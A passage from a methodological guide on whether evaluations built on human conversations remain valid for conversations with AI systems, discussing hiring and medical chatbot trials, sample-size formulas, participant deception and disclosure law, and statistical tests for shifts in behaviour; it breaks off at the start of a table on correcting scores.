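The AI group received 12% more offers, a difference of 1.03 percentage points. The published counts imply a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.6 points. The percentages include everyone assigned to each group, so applicants who refused the AI count as receiving no offer. Transcripts show that in 5% of AI-led interviews the applicant did not want to keep speaking to an AI, and in another 7% the AI system failed. Analysing only completed interviews would have hidden both problems.

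The result surprised the firm's recruiters. In a survey, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be lower quality, and only 15% expected applicants interviewed by AI to receive more offers.

Of those who accepted an offer after an AI interview, 60% were still employed a month after starting, compared with 57% after a human interview. This counts against one possible explanation, that recruiters simply became less strict after AI interviews, because more of the people they hired should then have been unsuitable. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version adds that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (2026), Jabarian says the improvement in retention lasted up to four months. Comparing only the people who were hired gives weaker evidence than comparing everyone assigned, because the interviewer may have influenced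 who was hired.

#### Applicants who chose the AI

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among those who applied remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment centre. Convenience probably explains part of the preference for the AI, as it could interview people at any time, including immediately.

Applicants who chose the AI scored lower on the language test (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6) and the analytical test (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100). If the firm let everyone choose, the people interviewed by AI would look somewhat weaker even if the AI had no effect. The selection effect seems modest. When Jabarian and Henkel compared people who chose an interviewer with people assigned to the same kind, three of the four differences in test scores were no longer significant after adjusting for the applicants' backgrounds.

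#### How recruiters used the interviews

Recruiters gave AI-led interviews an average score of 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for interviews they had led themselves. Fewer applicants got the lowest score after an AI-led interview, but about as many got the highest.

Recruiters also seem to have relied less on interview scores when the AI did the interview. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9-point increase in the chance of an offer after a human interview, but only about 4 points after an AI interview. Adjusting for applicants' backgrounds and for differences between recruiters and jobs narrows the gap, to 10 points after a human interview and 7 after an AI one. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test after AI interviews. The same interview score therefore implied a different chance of an offer, which would matter to anyone who used old scores to predict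 offers.

The scores come from applicants who visited a recruitment centre, because recruiters did not have to record scores for the others. At the centres, recruiters interviewed applicants face to face while the AI interviewed them by telephone, so part of the difference in scores may come from the channel. Remote applicants spoke by telephone in both groups, so their results are better for judging the effect of the interviewer alone.

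#### What the experiment leaves unexplained

The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. The 2026 version attributes much of the AI's success to this kind of consistency, and the transcripts fit that explanation. But applicants also knew they were talking to an AI, which may have made them more relaxed, more careful or less open. No group talked to an AI introduced as a human, or to a human introduced as an AI, so the increase of about one percentage point in offers could be a label effect of zero plus a reply effect of +1, or a label effect of −2 plus a reply effect of +3.

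The firm also handled the two groups' interviews differently. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had led, and they judged those without having conducted them. Decisions took longer in the AI group. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days, compared with 2.6 days in the human group.

The result is enough for a firm deciding whether to adopt the whole process, but not for one that wants to apply its old interview scale to AI-led interviews. That firm could have other recruiters score transcripts from both groups without telling them who led each interview. The scores would still reflect both the label and the replies, but no longer the recruiters' opinion of AI or of their own interviews, unless the wording revealed who the interviewer was.

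### How many people to recruit

An experiment with too few people can easily miss a change that matters. The number needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much people vary. For an average such as the length of a report, the usual formula for the number in each of two equal groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the experiment would detect a true difference of size δ four times out of five.

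Reis and colleagues found that symptom reports for an AI were about 27 characters shorter. If we assume, for this example, a standard deviation of 110 characters, detecting that difference would require 2 × 7.85 × (110 / 27)², or about 260 people per group. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many.

The standard deviation should come from a pilot or old records, because a wrong guess changes the required sample size a lot. With a standard deviation of 150 characters, the experiment would need about 485 people per group. Collecting several answers from each person can reduce that number, because averaging them removes some of the variation. In Guven and colleagues' interviews, the average length of a person's answers had a standard deviation of about 63 characters, and at that level the experiment would need about 86 people per group. But Guven and colleagues asked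 different questions, and the clinic's patients might vary more.

Yes-or-no behaviours usually need more people. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of urgent patients who mention a warning sign, the clinic needs about 290 urgent patients per group. If only one patient in ten is urgent, it has to assign about 2,900 patients to each group. To detect a fall from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,090 urgent patients per group, so it would have to assign nearly 11,000 patients to each.

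A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing has changed. Guven and colleagues found no significant difference in how specific people's answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their interval ran from 0.71 points lower with the AI to 0.36 points higher. They point out that a half-point difference would matter and is still possible. The owner of an evaluation should decide beforehand how large a change it can tolerate, then check whether the whole interval lies within that limit.

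### Deceiving participants about the partner

An organisation can replace the partner or offer people a choice without lying to anyone. Crossing the label with the partner requires deceiving people in two of the four groups, and changing only the label usually requires deceiving people in one of the two groups.

Kleinert and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee and told participants the truth by email two weeks after data collection ended. The delay stopped participants from warning others, but those who took part on the first day waited almost four months. Such a wait may be acceptable for students exchanging memories, but a patient who believes a nurse has read about their chest pain might not seek other help, so a clinic should use invented cases or reveal the truth immediately.

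Deception also does not convince everyone. If 20% of each group believe the opposite of what they were told and behave accordingly, the measured label effect is only 60% of the true one (0.80 − 0.20). A true difference of 27 characters would appear as about 16, and the experiment would need about 725 people per group instead of 260. Researchers should therefore ask participants at the end who they thought their partner was, and report the answers. They should keep the doubters in the main analysis, because these people may also differ in other ways.

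An experiment can avoid deception by using written submissions. A clinic can tell half its patients that a doctor will read their report first and the other half that an AI will, and then do that. Patients finish their reports before anyone responds, so the comparison still isolates the label effect.

The law also limits deception. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly told they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this is obvious from the context. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty applies from 2 August 2026, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's narrower bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them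 something or influence their vote.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which may cover a university experiment. The exemption may not cover a company testing a commercial chatbot on its own customers, and such a company should check for later amendments and guidance. Article 50 does not cover a human replying under an AI label, but consumer law, privacy law and research ethics still apply.

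Because of the disclosure duty, a company in the EU normally could not offer a service in which customers talk to an AI while believing it is human. Testing a group that believes this can help explain why behaviour changes, but a forecast of how customers will behave has to come from people who know they are talking to an AI.

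## Measuring the change from conversation records

Some organisations can't run an experiment, for instance because they have already replaced their staff with a chatbot. They may still have conversation records from before and after the change. Comparing these records can show how people's messages differ, but without random assignment, the comparison can't separate the label, reply and selection effects from other differences between the two sets.

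### Making the records comparable

The analyst should first find conversations that differ only in whether the partner was a person or an AI. If a bank's chatbot handles forgotten passwords and its staff handle fraud, the analyst should compare only the requests that both receive. Typed chats should be compared with typed chats, in the same language and from about the same period.

Conversation records can change within a few months. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. The share of ChatGPT's replies that software flagged as toxic fell sharply after June 2023, and the researchers believe the main reason was that OpenAI updated the model. Records can also contain traffic that isn't real conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of activity in a later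 version of WildChat and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of that activity.

Public collections of AI conversations rarely include a close human equivalent. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compares AI chat with film and television subtitles, and AI coding help with posts from a question-and-answer site. These matches are rough, partly because screenwriters wrote most of the subtitle dialogue.

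The conclusion can depend on which human conversations are used for comparison. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more often than usual people use a type of word, such as articles or pronouns, when their partner has just used it. The average increase was 3.5 percentage points for WildChat users, who were talking to ChatGPT, 3.6 for people in everyday conversations and about 2 in technical support chats. People therefore seem to adapt to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other in everyday conversations, but more than they do in technical support chats.

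### Separating the person's turns from the partner's

If an evaluation judges people by what they say, the analyst should compare only the people's turns. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) had 78 learners of German look for differences between pictures, once with a classmate and once with an AI. The learners' turns averaged 18.0 words with the AI and 12.1 with the classmate, but they took only about 22 turns with the AI, compared with 67 with the classmate. They said more per turn but only about half as much overall. Counting both speakers together would have mixed this change with the AI's long turns.

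Separating the turns shows who wrote the words, but not why they wrote that way. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) found that, in 18,000 simulated cooking conversations, AI replies were up to 90% longer when the simulated user asked engaged questions than when it wrote as briefly as possible. A real user's next message would then depend partly on those longer replies.

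A person's first message is especially useful because they write it before the partner has replied. A difference in first messages can't be caused by the partner's replies, unless the chatbot opens with a greeting that a human would not have used. It can still come from the label, from different people choosing the chatbot, or from poor matching.

### How length distorts a comparison

The analyst can then compare the features the evaluation depends on, such as whether a symptom report mentions a warning sign. Differences in length can distort this comparison. Suppose one word in a hundred is a hedge such as "perhaps", whoever is writing. About 18% of 20-word messages will contain at least one hedge, compared with 95% of 300-word messages.

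Dividing the number of hedges by the number of words solves this problem but can create another. A message usually contains only one greeting, and a single "hello" is 5% of a 20-word message but 0.3% of a 300-word one. The longer message would seem less polite even though both contain the same greeting. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study in which the AI wrote 6.7 words for every word from the user, therefore reports both raw and adjusted figures and notes where they differ.

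Length can also make two people seem to copy each other's style. Long messages tend to get long replies, and long messages contain more of every kind of word. In *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) examined eight kinds of common words in US Supreme Court hearings. Once they accounted for reply length, the apparent matching of impersonal pronouns fell to about a seventh of its original size. In the judges' replies to lawyers, the matching almost disappeared for five of the eight kinds.

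Blevins' measure may have the opposite problem. Suppose people are 10 percentage points more likely to use an article after a message that contains one than after a message that doesn't. The measure compares their replies to messages with an article against all their replies, so the score is 10 points multiplied by the share of the partner's messages without an article. The score is 4 points if 40% of a human's short messages have no article, but only 0.5 points if 5% of an AI's long messages have none. The measure could therefore understate how much people adapt to ChatGPT.

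An analyst can limit the comparison to messages of similar length, but this may remove part of the change they want to measure. If patients write shorter reports because an AI will read them, the shorter length is part of the label effect. It is best to report the comparison with and without this limit.

### Testing for differences nobody listed

A comparison of chosen features will miss any difference the analyst didn't think of. The classifier two-sample test looks for differences of any kind. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to guess whether each message was written to a human or to an AI. If people write the same way to both, the classifier can do no better than chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure, which works like this for conversation records:

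1. Take equal numbers of people's messages to humans and to the AI, and label each one accordingly.
2. Randomly divide them into a training set and a held-out set, keeping all of one person's messages in the same set. Otherwise the classifier may only be recognising individuals.
3. Train the classifier on the training set.
4. Have it guess the label of each held-out message, and calculate the share it gets right.
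5. Compare that share with the 50% expected by chance.

Suppose the classifier classifies 62% of 1,000 held-out messages correctly, and half of the messages were written to an AI. If it were guessing, its accuracy would have a standard error of √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The result is 0.12 / 0.0158, or about 7.6, standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, a gap far too large to be luck.

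This calculation assumes that the messages are independent, but messages from the same conversation usually aren't. Suppose the 1,000 messages come from 100 conversations with ten messages each, and the classifier's successes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error is then √(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 1.7 times as large, and the result is only 4.5 standard errors above chance. Using one message per person avoids the problem.

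The test is unsuitable for small collections of messages because those used to train the classifier can't also be used to measure its accuracy, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out. With 100 held-out messages, an accuracy of 62% would be only 2.4 standard errors above chance. An accuracy close to 50% doesn't prove that people write the same way, since a better classifier might have found a difference.

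Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest finding out what has changed by looking at the examples the classifier was most confident about and the features it relied on most. A language model can also propose explanations. *SimulatorArena* (2025) gave one the messages of real and simulated users, without the AI's replies, and asked it for measurable features of writing style that distinguished the two groups. An analyst could do the same with messages to humans and to an AI, then check the proposed features on new conversations.

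### Why a detectable difference may not matter

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats detecting a shift and judging whether it is harmful as separate problems. For example, if patients write "Dear doctor" to a doctor but don't greet a chatbot, a classifier will easily tell the two sets of reports apart, but a triage rule that ignores greetings will give the same verdicts as before.

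The reverse can also happen. In the invented triage example, the rule's sensitivity falls from 80% to 72.5%, but the share of all reports that mention the warning sign falls only from 17% to 16%. A classifier that relied on this difference alone would be right at most 50.5% of the time, and reliably distinguishing that from chance would take nearly 80,000 held-out reports. A clinic could therefore get a reassuring test result while its rule was missing many more urgent patients than before.

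Differences in length or topic alone can also produce high accuracy. To check the effect of length, the analyst can train a second classifier that uses only the number of words. If it reaches 61% and the full classifier reaches 62%, wording adds little beyond length. To check the effect of topic, the analyst can repeat the test within each kind of request, such as forgotten passwords.

It also helps to run the test on two sets of conversations with humans, such as those from two different months. If a classifier can tell these apart 60% of the time, 62% accuracy at telling conversations with humans from conversations with the AI is much weaker evidence that people behave differently toward the AI.

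### Politeness and morality in conversations with ChatGPT

Mitiaeva and Xiao's *Talking Past the Machine* uses the WildChat collection for conversations with ChatGPT and the Topical-Chat collection for conversations between people. Software scored each message for politeness markers and for five kinds of moral content. The table compares the two speakers within each collection. A figure of 0 means neither speaker scored consistently higher.

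| Feature | ChatGPT compared with its user | One person compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Authority | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Emotional language | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Structure, such as questions and conjunctions | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Softening, such as hedges and apologies | −0.04 | 0.09 |

ChatGPT expressed more moral content and emotion than its users, while partners in the human conversations expressed nearly equal amounts. Mitiaeva and Xiao also conclude, from users softening their messages more, that users were more socially careful than ChatGPT. The evidence for this is weak because the difference in softening is smaller than that between the two people in Topical-Chat.

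They then examined how similar successive messages were in vocabulary, style and emotion. Softening by a person was associated with greater similarity in the next exchange, while softening by ChatGPT was associated with less. In both collections, giving the other side room to shape the conversation was associated with greater similarity. These are correlations, so they don't show that a more apologetic chatbot would drive people away.

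Mitiaeva and Xiao report that the responder's messages averaged 1,008 words in WildChat and 63 in Topical-Chat after cleaning, a ratio of 16 to 1. Before cleaning, the averages were 1,718 and 107.

These are probably character counts. *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced that collection, reports an average of only 19.7 words per message, which is roughly 107 characters. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 441 tokens, or pieces of words, for ChatGPT's replies, which would also fit 1,718 characters much better than 1,718 words. The ratio is about 16 to 1 in either unit, so the confound remains.

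Comparing speakers within each collection avoids some of the problem, but ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long as its users' messages. The politeness scores are divided by length, so a single apology counts for less in a long reply. The moral scores aren't adjusted for length, so a longer reply may score higher simply because it has more room for moral language.

Length also limits the measure of shared vocabulary, which divides the number of different words that appear in both messages by the number that appear in either. If a message has 20 different words and the reply has 160, the score can't exceed 12.5%, even if the reply repeats every word. Mitiaeva and Xiao found that controlling for length did not reverse any of the links with similarity. This makes the direction of those links more credible, but not their size or the differences between speakers in the table.

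The topics differ too. Zhao and colleagues classified about 62% of a sample of WildChat requests as help with writing, including creative writing. If a user asks for a story about a loyal soldier, the loyalty in the reply is part of the story. In Topical-Chat, paid workers discussed reading material for at least 20 turns and received a bonus for exceptionally good conversations.

The study measures both the person and the AI, but it can't show how much people changed. The gap in moral language between ChatGPT and its users could be wide because ChatGPT uses more of it than a person would, even if the users write exactly as they would to a person.

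### Scores for the AI's side of a conversation

Bokkahalli Satish, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Metrics for Evaluating Spoken Conversational Systems*, introduced a score for how closely spoken conversations resemble successful human ones. It covers pace, rhythm and turn-taking. For each feature, the researchers calculate how far the conversations are from a set of successful human conversations (d₁) and from a contrasting set (d₂):

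score = 100 × d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

A score of 100 means that the conversations match the successful ones, and 50 means that they are equally far from both sets.

The researchers applied the score to 296 calls between a person and an AI and 76 between two people. When the contrasting set was moderately successful human conversations, human partners scored 59.2 for speech rate and AI partners scored 46.6. When it was synthetic conversations between AIs, the scores were 72.9 and 39.2. Changing the contrasting set widened the gap from about 13 points to about 34 for the same calls, so a score means little unless readers know which set was used.

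The pace and rhythm scores measure the AI, because they come from its speech. Turn-taking depends on both sides, since either can pause for a long time or interrupt. To find out whether people speak differently to an AI, an analyst would have to calculate pace and rhythm from the callers' speech.

*HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) also measured the AI. It compared 73 conversations in which a human actor played a cancer patient with 73 in which an AI did. GPT-5 rated only the patient's side on 16 statements, such as whether the replies were brief and casual, and a formula fitted to earlier conversations combined the ratings into a score. The human patients averaged −1.66 and the AI patients −4.68. A randomly chosen human patient would score higher than a randomly chosen AI patient about 91% of the time.

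The conversations came from an experiment that Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*. Health workers and students practised with the AI patient, and conversations with actors tested their skills before and after training. The AI always played the same patient, but the actors played three cases.

Hasan and colleagues' appendix also covers the people playing the doctor. They took about half as many turns with the AI as with an actor (5.5 against 10.6), and their turns were about the same length (33.8 words against 32.1), so they said roughly 190 words to the AI and 340 to an actor. The difference could be a response to the AI, but people may also say less when practising than when being assessed.

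## Testing whether the evaluation still gives the right verdicts

To learn whether an evaluation transfers, its owner has to compare its verdicts on conversations with the AI against the truth, or the best available evidence of it. Measuring how people's behaviour changes does not show whether those verdicts are right.

### Average, ranking and prediction

There are three things to test, and which matters most depends on how the organisation uses the scores.

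- The average holds if results with the AI are as good overall as the evaluation implies. This matters to a company that requires a minimum standard before it launches a chatbot.
- The ranking holds if the evaluation puts systems or people in the order they would have in real use. This matters when choosing between chatbots or picking the ten best applicants.
- The prediction holds if a score still goes with the outcome it stands for, such as a diagnosis of depression or success in a job.

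Suppose a company tests three chatbots on old conversations between customers and staff, then measures how many problems each one solves for real customers. The table shows two possible results.

| Problems solved (invented) | Old conversations | Live use, first case | Live use, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Chatbot B | 85% | 65% | 85% |
| Chatbot C | 80% | 60% | 90% |
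| Average of the three | 85% | 65% | 85% |

In the first case, every score is 20 points too high but the order is right. The company would correctly choose A, but if its minimum standard is 75%, it would launch a chatbot that falls short. In the second case, the overall average is right but the order is backwards, so the company would choose the worst of the three.

Testing a prediction requires evidence from outside the conversation. A clinic whose chatbot screens for depression could have mental health professionals interview some of the patients soon after the screening. The interviews should include patients who screened negative, because any cases the chatbot missed will be among them.

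Suppose the chatbot flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and interviews confirm depression in 120 of them. The professionals also interview a random 200 of the other 800 and find depression in 10, which suggests about 40 missed cases among the 800. The chatbot therefore caught about 120 of 160 cases, or 75%. Because the estimate of missed cases is based on only 10 patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 86%. The clinic can compare this range with the share that the questionnaire caught when people asked the questions.

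### Recorded dialogues and live conversations

In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested whether a ranking of systems based on human conversations still holds when people talk to the systems themselves. They used QuAC, a collection of dialogues in which one person asks about a passage they can't see and another answers from it. In the usual test, a system receives each recorded question along with the earlier questions and the human's answers to them. Its score depends on how many words its answer shares with the recorded answer.

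The researchers then had paid workers hold 1,446 live conversations with four systems, and three people judged whether each answer was correct.

| System | Score on recorded dialogues | Accuracy in live conversations | Live questions the passage could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 82.6% | 34.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 81.0% | 20.6% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 87.8% | 34.1% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 87.9% | 33.2% |

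The two scores measure different things, so only the systems' rankings can be compared. BERT and GraphFlow swapped places in live conversation, and ExCorD's lead over HAM disappeared. The researchers also checked which of two systems did better on each passage. The recorded and live results matched less than 70% of the time, while guessing would have matched the live result about half the time.

The swap could be due to chance. It depends on a difference of 1.6 percentage points, which has a standard error of about 0.9 points with about 3,700 questions per system. The true standard error is probably larger, because questions from the same conversation tend to be alike.

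BERT declined to answer 42.3% of questions, and GraphFlow only 14.7%. Li and colleagues explain that people who get more answers can ask better follow-up questions. People talking to BERT asked more questions with no answer in the passage, and BERT was marked correct for declining them. On questions that did have an answer, GraphFlow was more accurate than BERT in live conversation too (83.2% against 75.9%).

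In the recorded dialogues, 20.2% of questions had no answer. If the live conversations had contained the same share, GraphFlow would have beaten BERT by 81.0% to 79.8%, the same ranking as in the recorded test. The live conversations had a different mix of questions, partly because of the systems' own replies.

Live accuracy may also give the wrong verdict. GraphFlow came last on that measure, but the figures imply that it gave a correct answer from the passage to 66% of all the questions people asked it, compared with 50% for BERT, 56% for HAM and 57% for ExCorD. A company that wants customers to leave with an answer might prefer GraphFlow.

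All four systems are far weaker than current ones, but tests with language models have also shown that results change once people are involved. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) collected 1,015 interactions across five kinds of task. The model that did worst without users sometimes matched or outperformed the others when people used it.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 exam questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into live conversations. Each participant saw a question and consulted either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate on average. When people consulted the models, its lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they first tried the question themselves.

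The order of the models held, although with only two models that could easily happen by chance. But a company that would pay more for the better model because of a 25-point lead might not for a 5-point lead. Chang and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because users' questions were less clear than the exam's, and because users sometimes noticed a model's mistakes, which would help Llama more since it made more of them.

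Accuracy on individual questions changed more than the models' ranking did. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with users was about 0.45. It would have been at least 0.88 if users had made no difference. A model's exam results are therefore a poor guide to which questions users will get wrong. Chang and colleagues started from an exam rather than human dialogues, so their study extends Li and colleagues' work but does not replicate it.

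### Medical knowledge and what users get from it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a much larger fall in accuracy. The trial gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever sources they would normally use at home.

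When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People who used their own sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using the models, and did about equally well at choosing the right action.

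The 60-point gap in naming conditions may exaggerate the problem. One relevant condition was enough to count as a success, so listing more conditions improved the chance of success, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The gap was about 12 points in the choice of action, which is a fairer comparison because everyone picked one of five options.

The models lost some accuracy before users had to decide anything, mentioning a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had not told them enough. Of 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information, and users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. When a relevant condition did come up, users included one in their final answer at most about half the time. The models usually suggested several conditions, and users were not very good at picking the right ones.

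The ranking of the models may also have changed. When tested alone, Command R+ did worst, naming a relevant condition in 90.8% of cases, and Llama 3 did best, at 99.2%. In conversation, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, in 73.2% of cases, compared with 67.0% for Llama 3. The margins of error for the conversations overlap, so the change in ranking could be due to chance.

Two common substitutes for real users did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

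The trial had no group that talked to a doctor, so it can't show whether people told the AI less than they would have told a person. They might have sent a doctor the same incomplete first message, and the doctor might have asked the right question. Participants were also describing a scenario they had read, not their own pain. The trial shows that exams and simulated patients failed to predict how real users would do, but it doesn't show that this was because people behave differently toward AI.

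#### Trials with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. One of the researchers responds to this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, citing studies of newer versions that suggest the same problems remain in triage.

Some of that newer evidence is disputed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which the system rated more than half of emergencies as able to wait 24 to 48 hours. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replicated that kind of test and attributes part of the failure to how the test presents its questions. The replication had no human participants, so it can't show how patients would fare.

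Researchers still test newer models alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* put patients' questions about breathing problems to three models. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. The paper concludes that such results don't establish that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

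The largest newer trial of people with symptoms of their own is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 13,917 participants to one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, while the other four drew out more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. The accuracy of these four was on average 27.6% higher than that of the user-led chatbot, judged against diagnoses that some participants had received from a health professional.

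This suggests that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out if it asks. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, while Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded. Patients can still pick the wrong diagnosis from a better list. Clinicians only read the finished conversations, so this trial also lacks a comparison with patients talking to a doctor.

Users' knowledge probably matters too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge a list of possible diagnoses. A company that tests its health chatbot on medically trained staff may therefore get a result that doesn't hold for its customers.

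None of these studies repeats the trial by Bean and colleagues with a current model and members of the public who have to reach their own conclusions, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

### An AI scorer that predicted careers better than recruiters did

By contrast, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that an automated evaluation built on human judgements can predict real outcomes. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They asked some applicants only to confirm that they were still interested, and invited others to either a live online interview with a person or a recorded one without an interviewer.

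A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool used only the transcripts. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three human experts. About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn to check their careers, and found around 80% of them.

The table shows how much more likely each outcome was, in percentage points, for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher.

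| Outcome after a year | AI's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Had found work, if previously unemployed | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Held a senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive. For new jobs, the ratio is slightly below two when each score is used alone, but much higher when both are used together (6.8 points versus 0.9).

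Both predictions are weak, however. The AI's score explained only 2% of the variation in who found a new job. In direct comparisons, its advantage over the recruiters fell just short of the usual 5% significance threshold for the first two outcomes. The advantage was clear for senior titles, but some applicants may already have held those titles when they applied. Finding a job also doesn't show how well someone performs in it.

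The AI and the recruiters often disagreed about who was best. Their scores had a correlation of 0.43, and men made up 48% of the AI's top quarter but 63% of the recruiters'. An employer that tested the AI by comparing its rankings with the recruiters' would probably have rejected it, even though it was the better predictor. Evidence of later outcomes, where available, is a better standard than the old human verdicts.

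The experiment compares two ways of scoring the same answers. Only 94 applicants were invited to a live interview, so it doesn't show whether answers in a recorded interview predict people's careers as well as answers in a live one would. An employer therefore couldn't conclude from it that a scoring scale developed in live interviews will also work for recorded ones.

### How prediction can hold while the pool changes

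Many applicants never reached the scoring stage. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% did so, compared with 68% who completed the live interview and 40% who completed the recorded one. The recorded interview therefore cut the share who continued by about 53% relative to the first group. Part of this drop must be due to the effort of an interview, since the first group only had to click a link.

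The AI seems to have had a small effect. When the employer told applicants that an AI would score their recording, they were only 3 percentage points less likely to complete it than applicants who expected a human to score it, a difference that could be due to chance. The recording put people off more than the AI did. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and expected to compete with more applicants.

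A score can still predict well after such losses because prediction concerns only how applicants with a given score turn out. In an invented example, an employer has 300 jobs and 1,000 applicants. 400 applicants would score high, and 60% of them would succeed if hired. The other 600 would score low, and 30% of them would succeed. A new interview format then makes half of each group drop out.

| Invented example | Everyone stays | Half of each group leaves |
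|---|---|---|
| High scorers available | 400 | 200 |
| Low scorers available | 600 | 300 |
| High scorers hired | 300 | 200 |
| Low scorers hired | 0 | 100 |
| Successful hires | 180 | 150 |

High scorers are still twice as likely to succeed as low scorers, so the scores predict success as well as they did before. But the employer ends up with 30 fewer successful hires because it has run out of high scorers.

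The prediction holds here because the people who left were just like those with the same score who stayed. It can fail if people leave for reasons that also affect how well they would do. If the most capable high scorers leave because they have other offers, perhaps only 50% of the remaining high scorers will succeed, so a high score no longer predicts the same success rate.

In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, strong applicants were about as likely to leave as others. Among those with a postgraduate degree, 41% completed the recorded interview, almost the same as the overall rate. Applicants who left have no interview scores, but the researchers had rated nearly everyone's CV, which allows a partial check. CV ratings still predicted who got a new job after more than half the applicants had left. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a 4.3-point higher chance of a new job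 among all applicants and a 5.4-point higher chance among those who completed a recorded interview.

An evaluator who relies on correlations may see a failure where there isn't one. If mostly low scorers leave, the remaining applicants' scores are closer together, and the correlation with success falls even if each score means the same as before. For example, a correlation of 0.30 falls to about 0.16 when the spread of scores halves. A safer check is to compare how often people with the same score succeed before and after the change.

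That comparison still leaves out everyone who dropped out. An employer should also count successful hires per 1,000 people invited, much as Jabarian and Henkel counted job offers among all the applicants they assigned to an interviewer.

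## Correcting the scores

An evaluation that gives wrong verdicts on conversations with an AI may still be useful if its owner can correct the scores. The table lists four ways to do this, starting with the one that usually needs the least new data.

| Repair | New data | What has to be true | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
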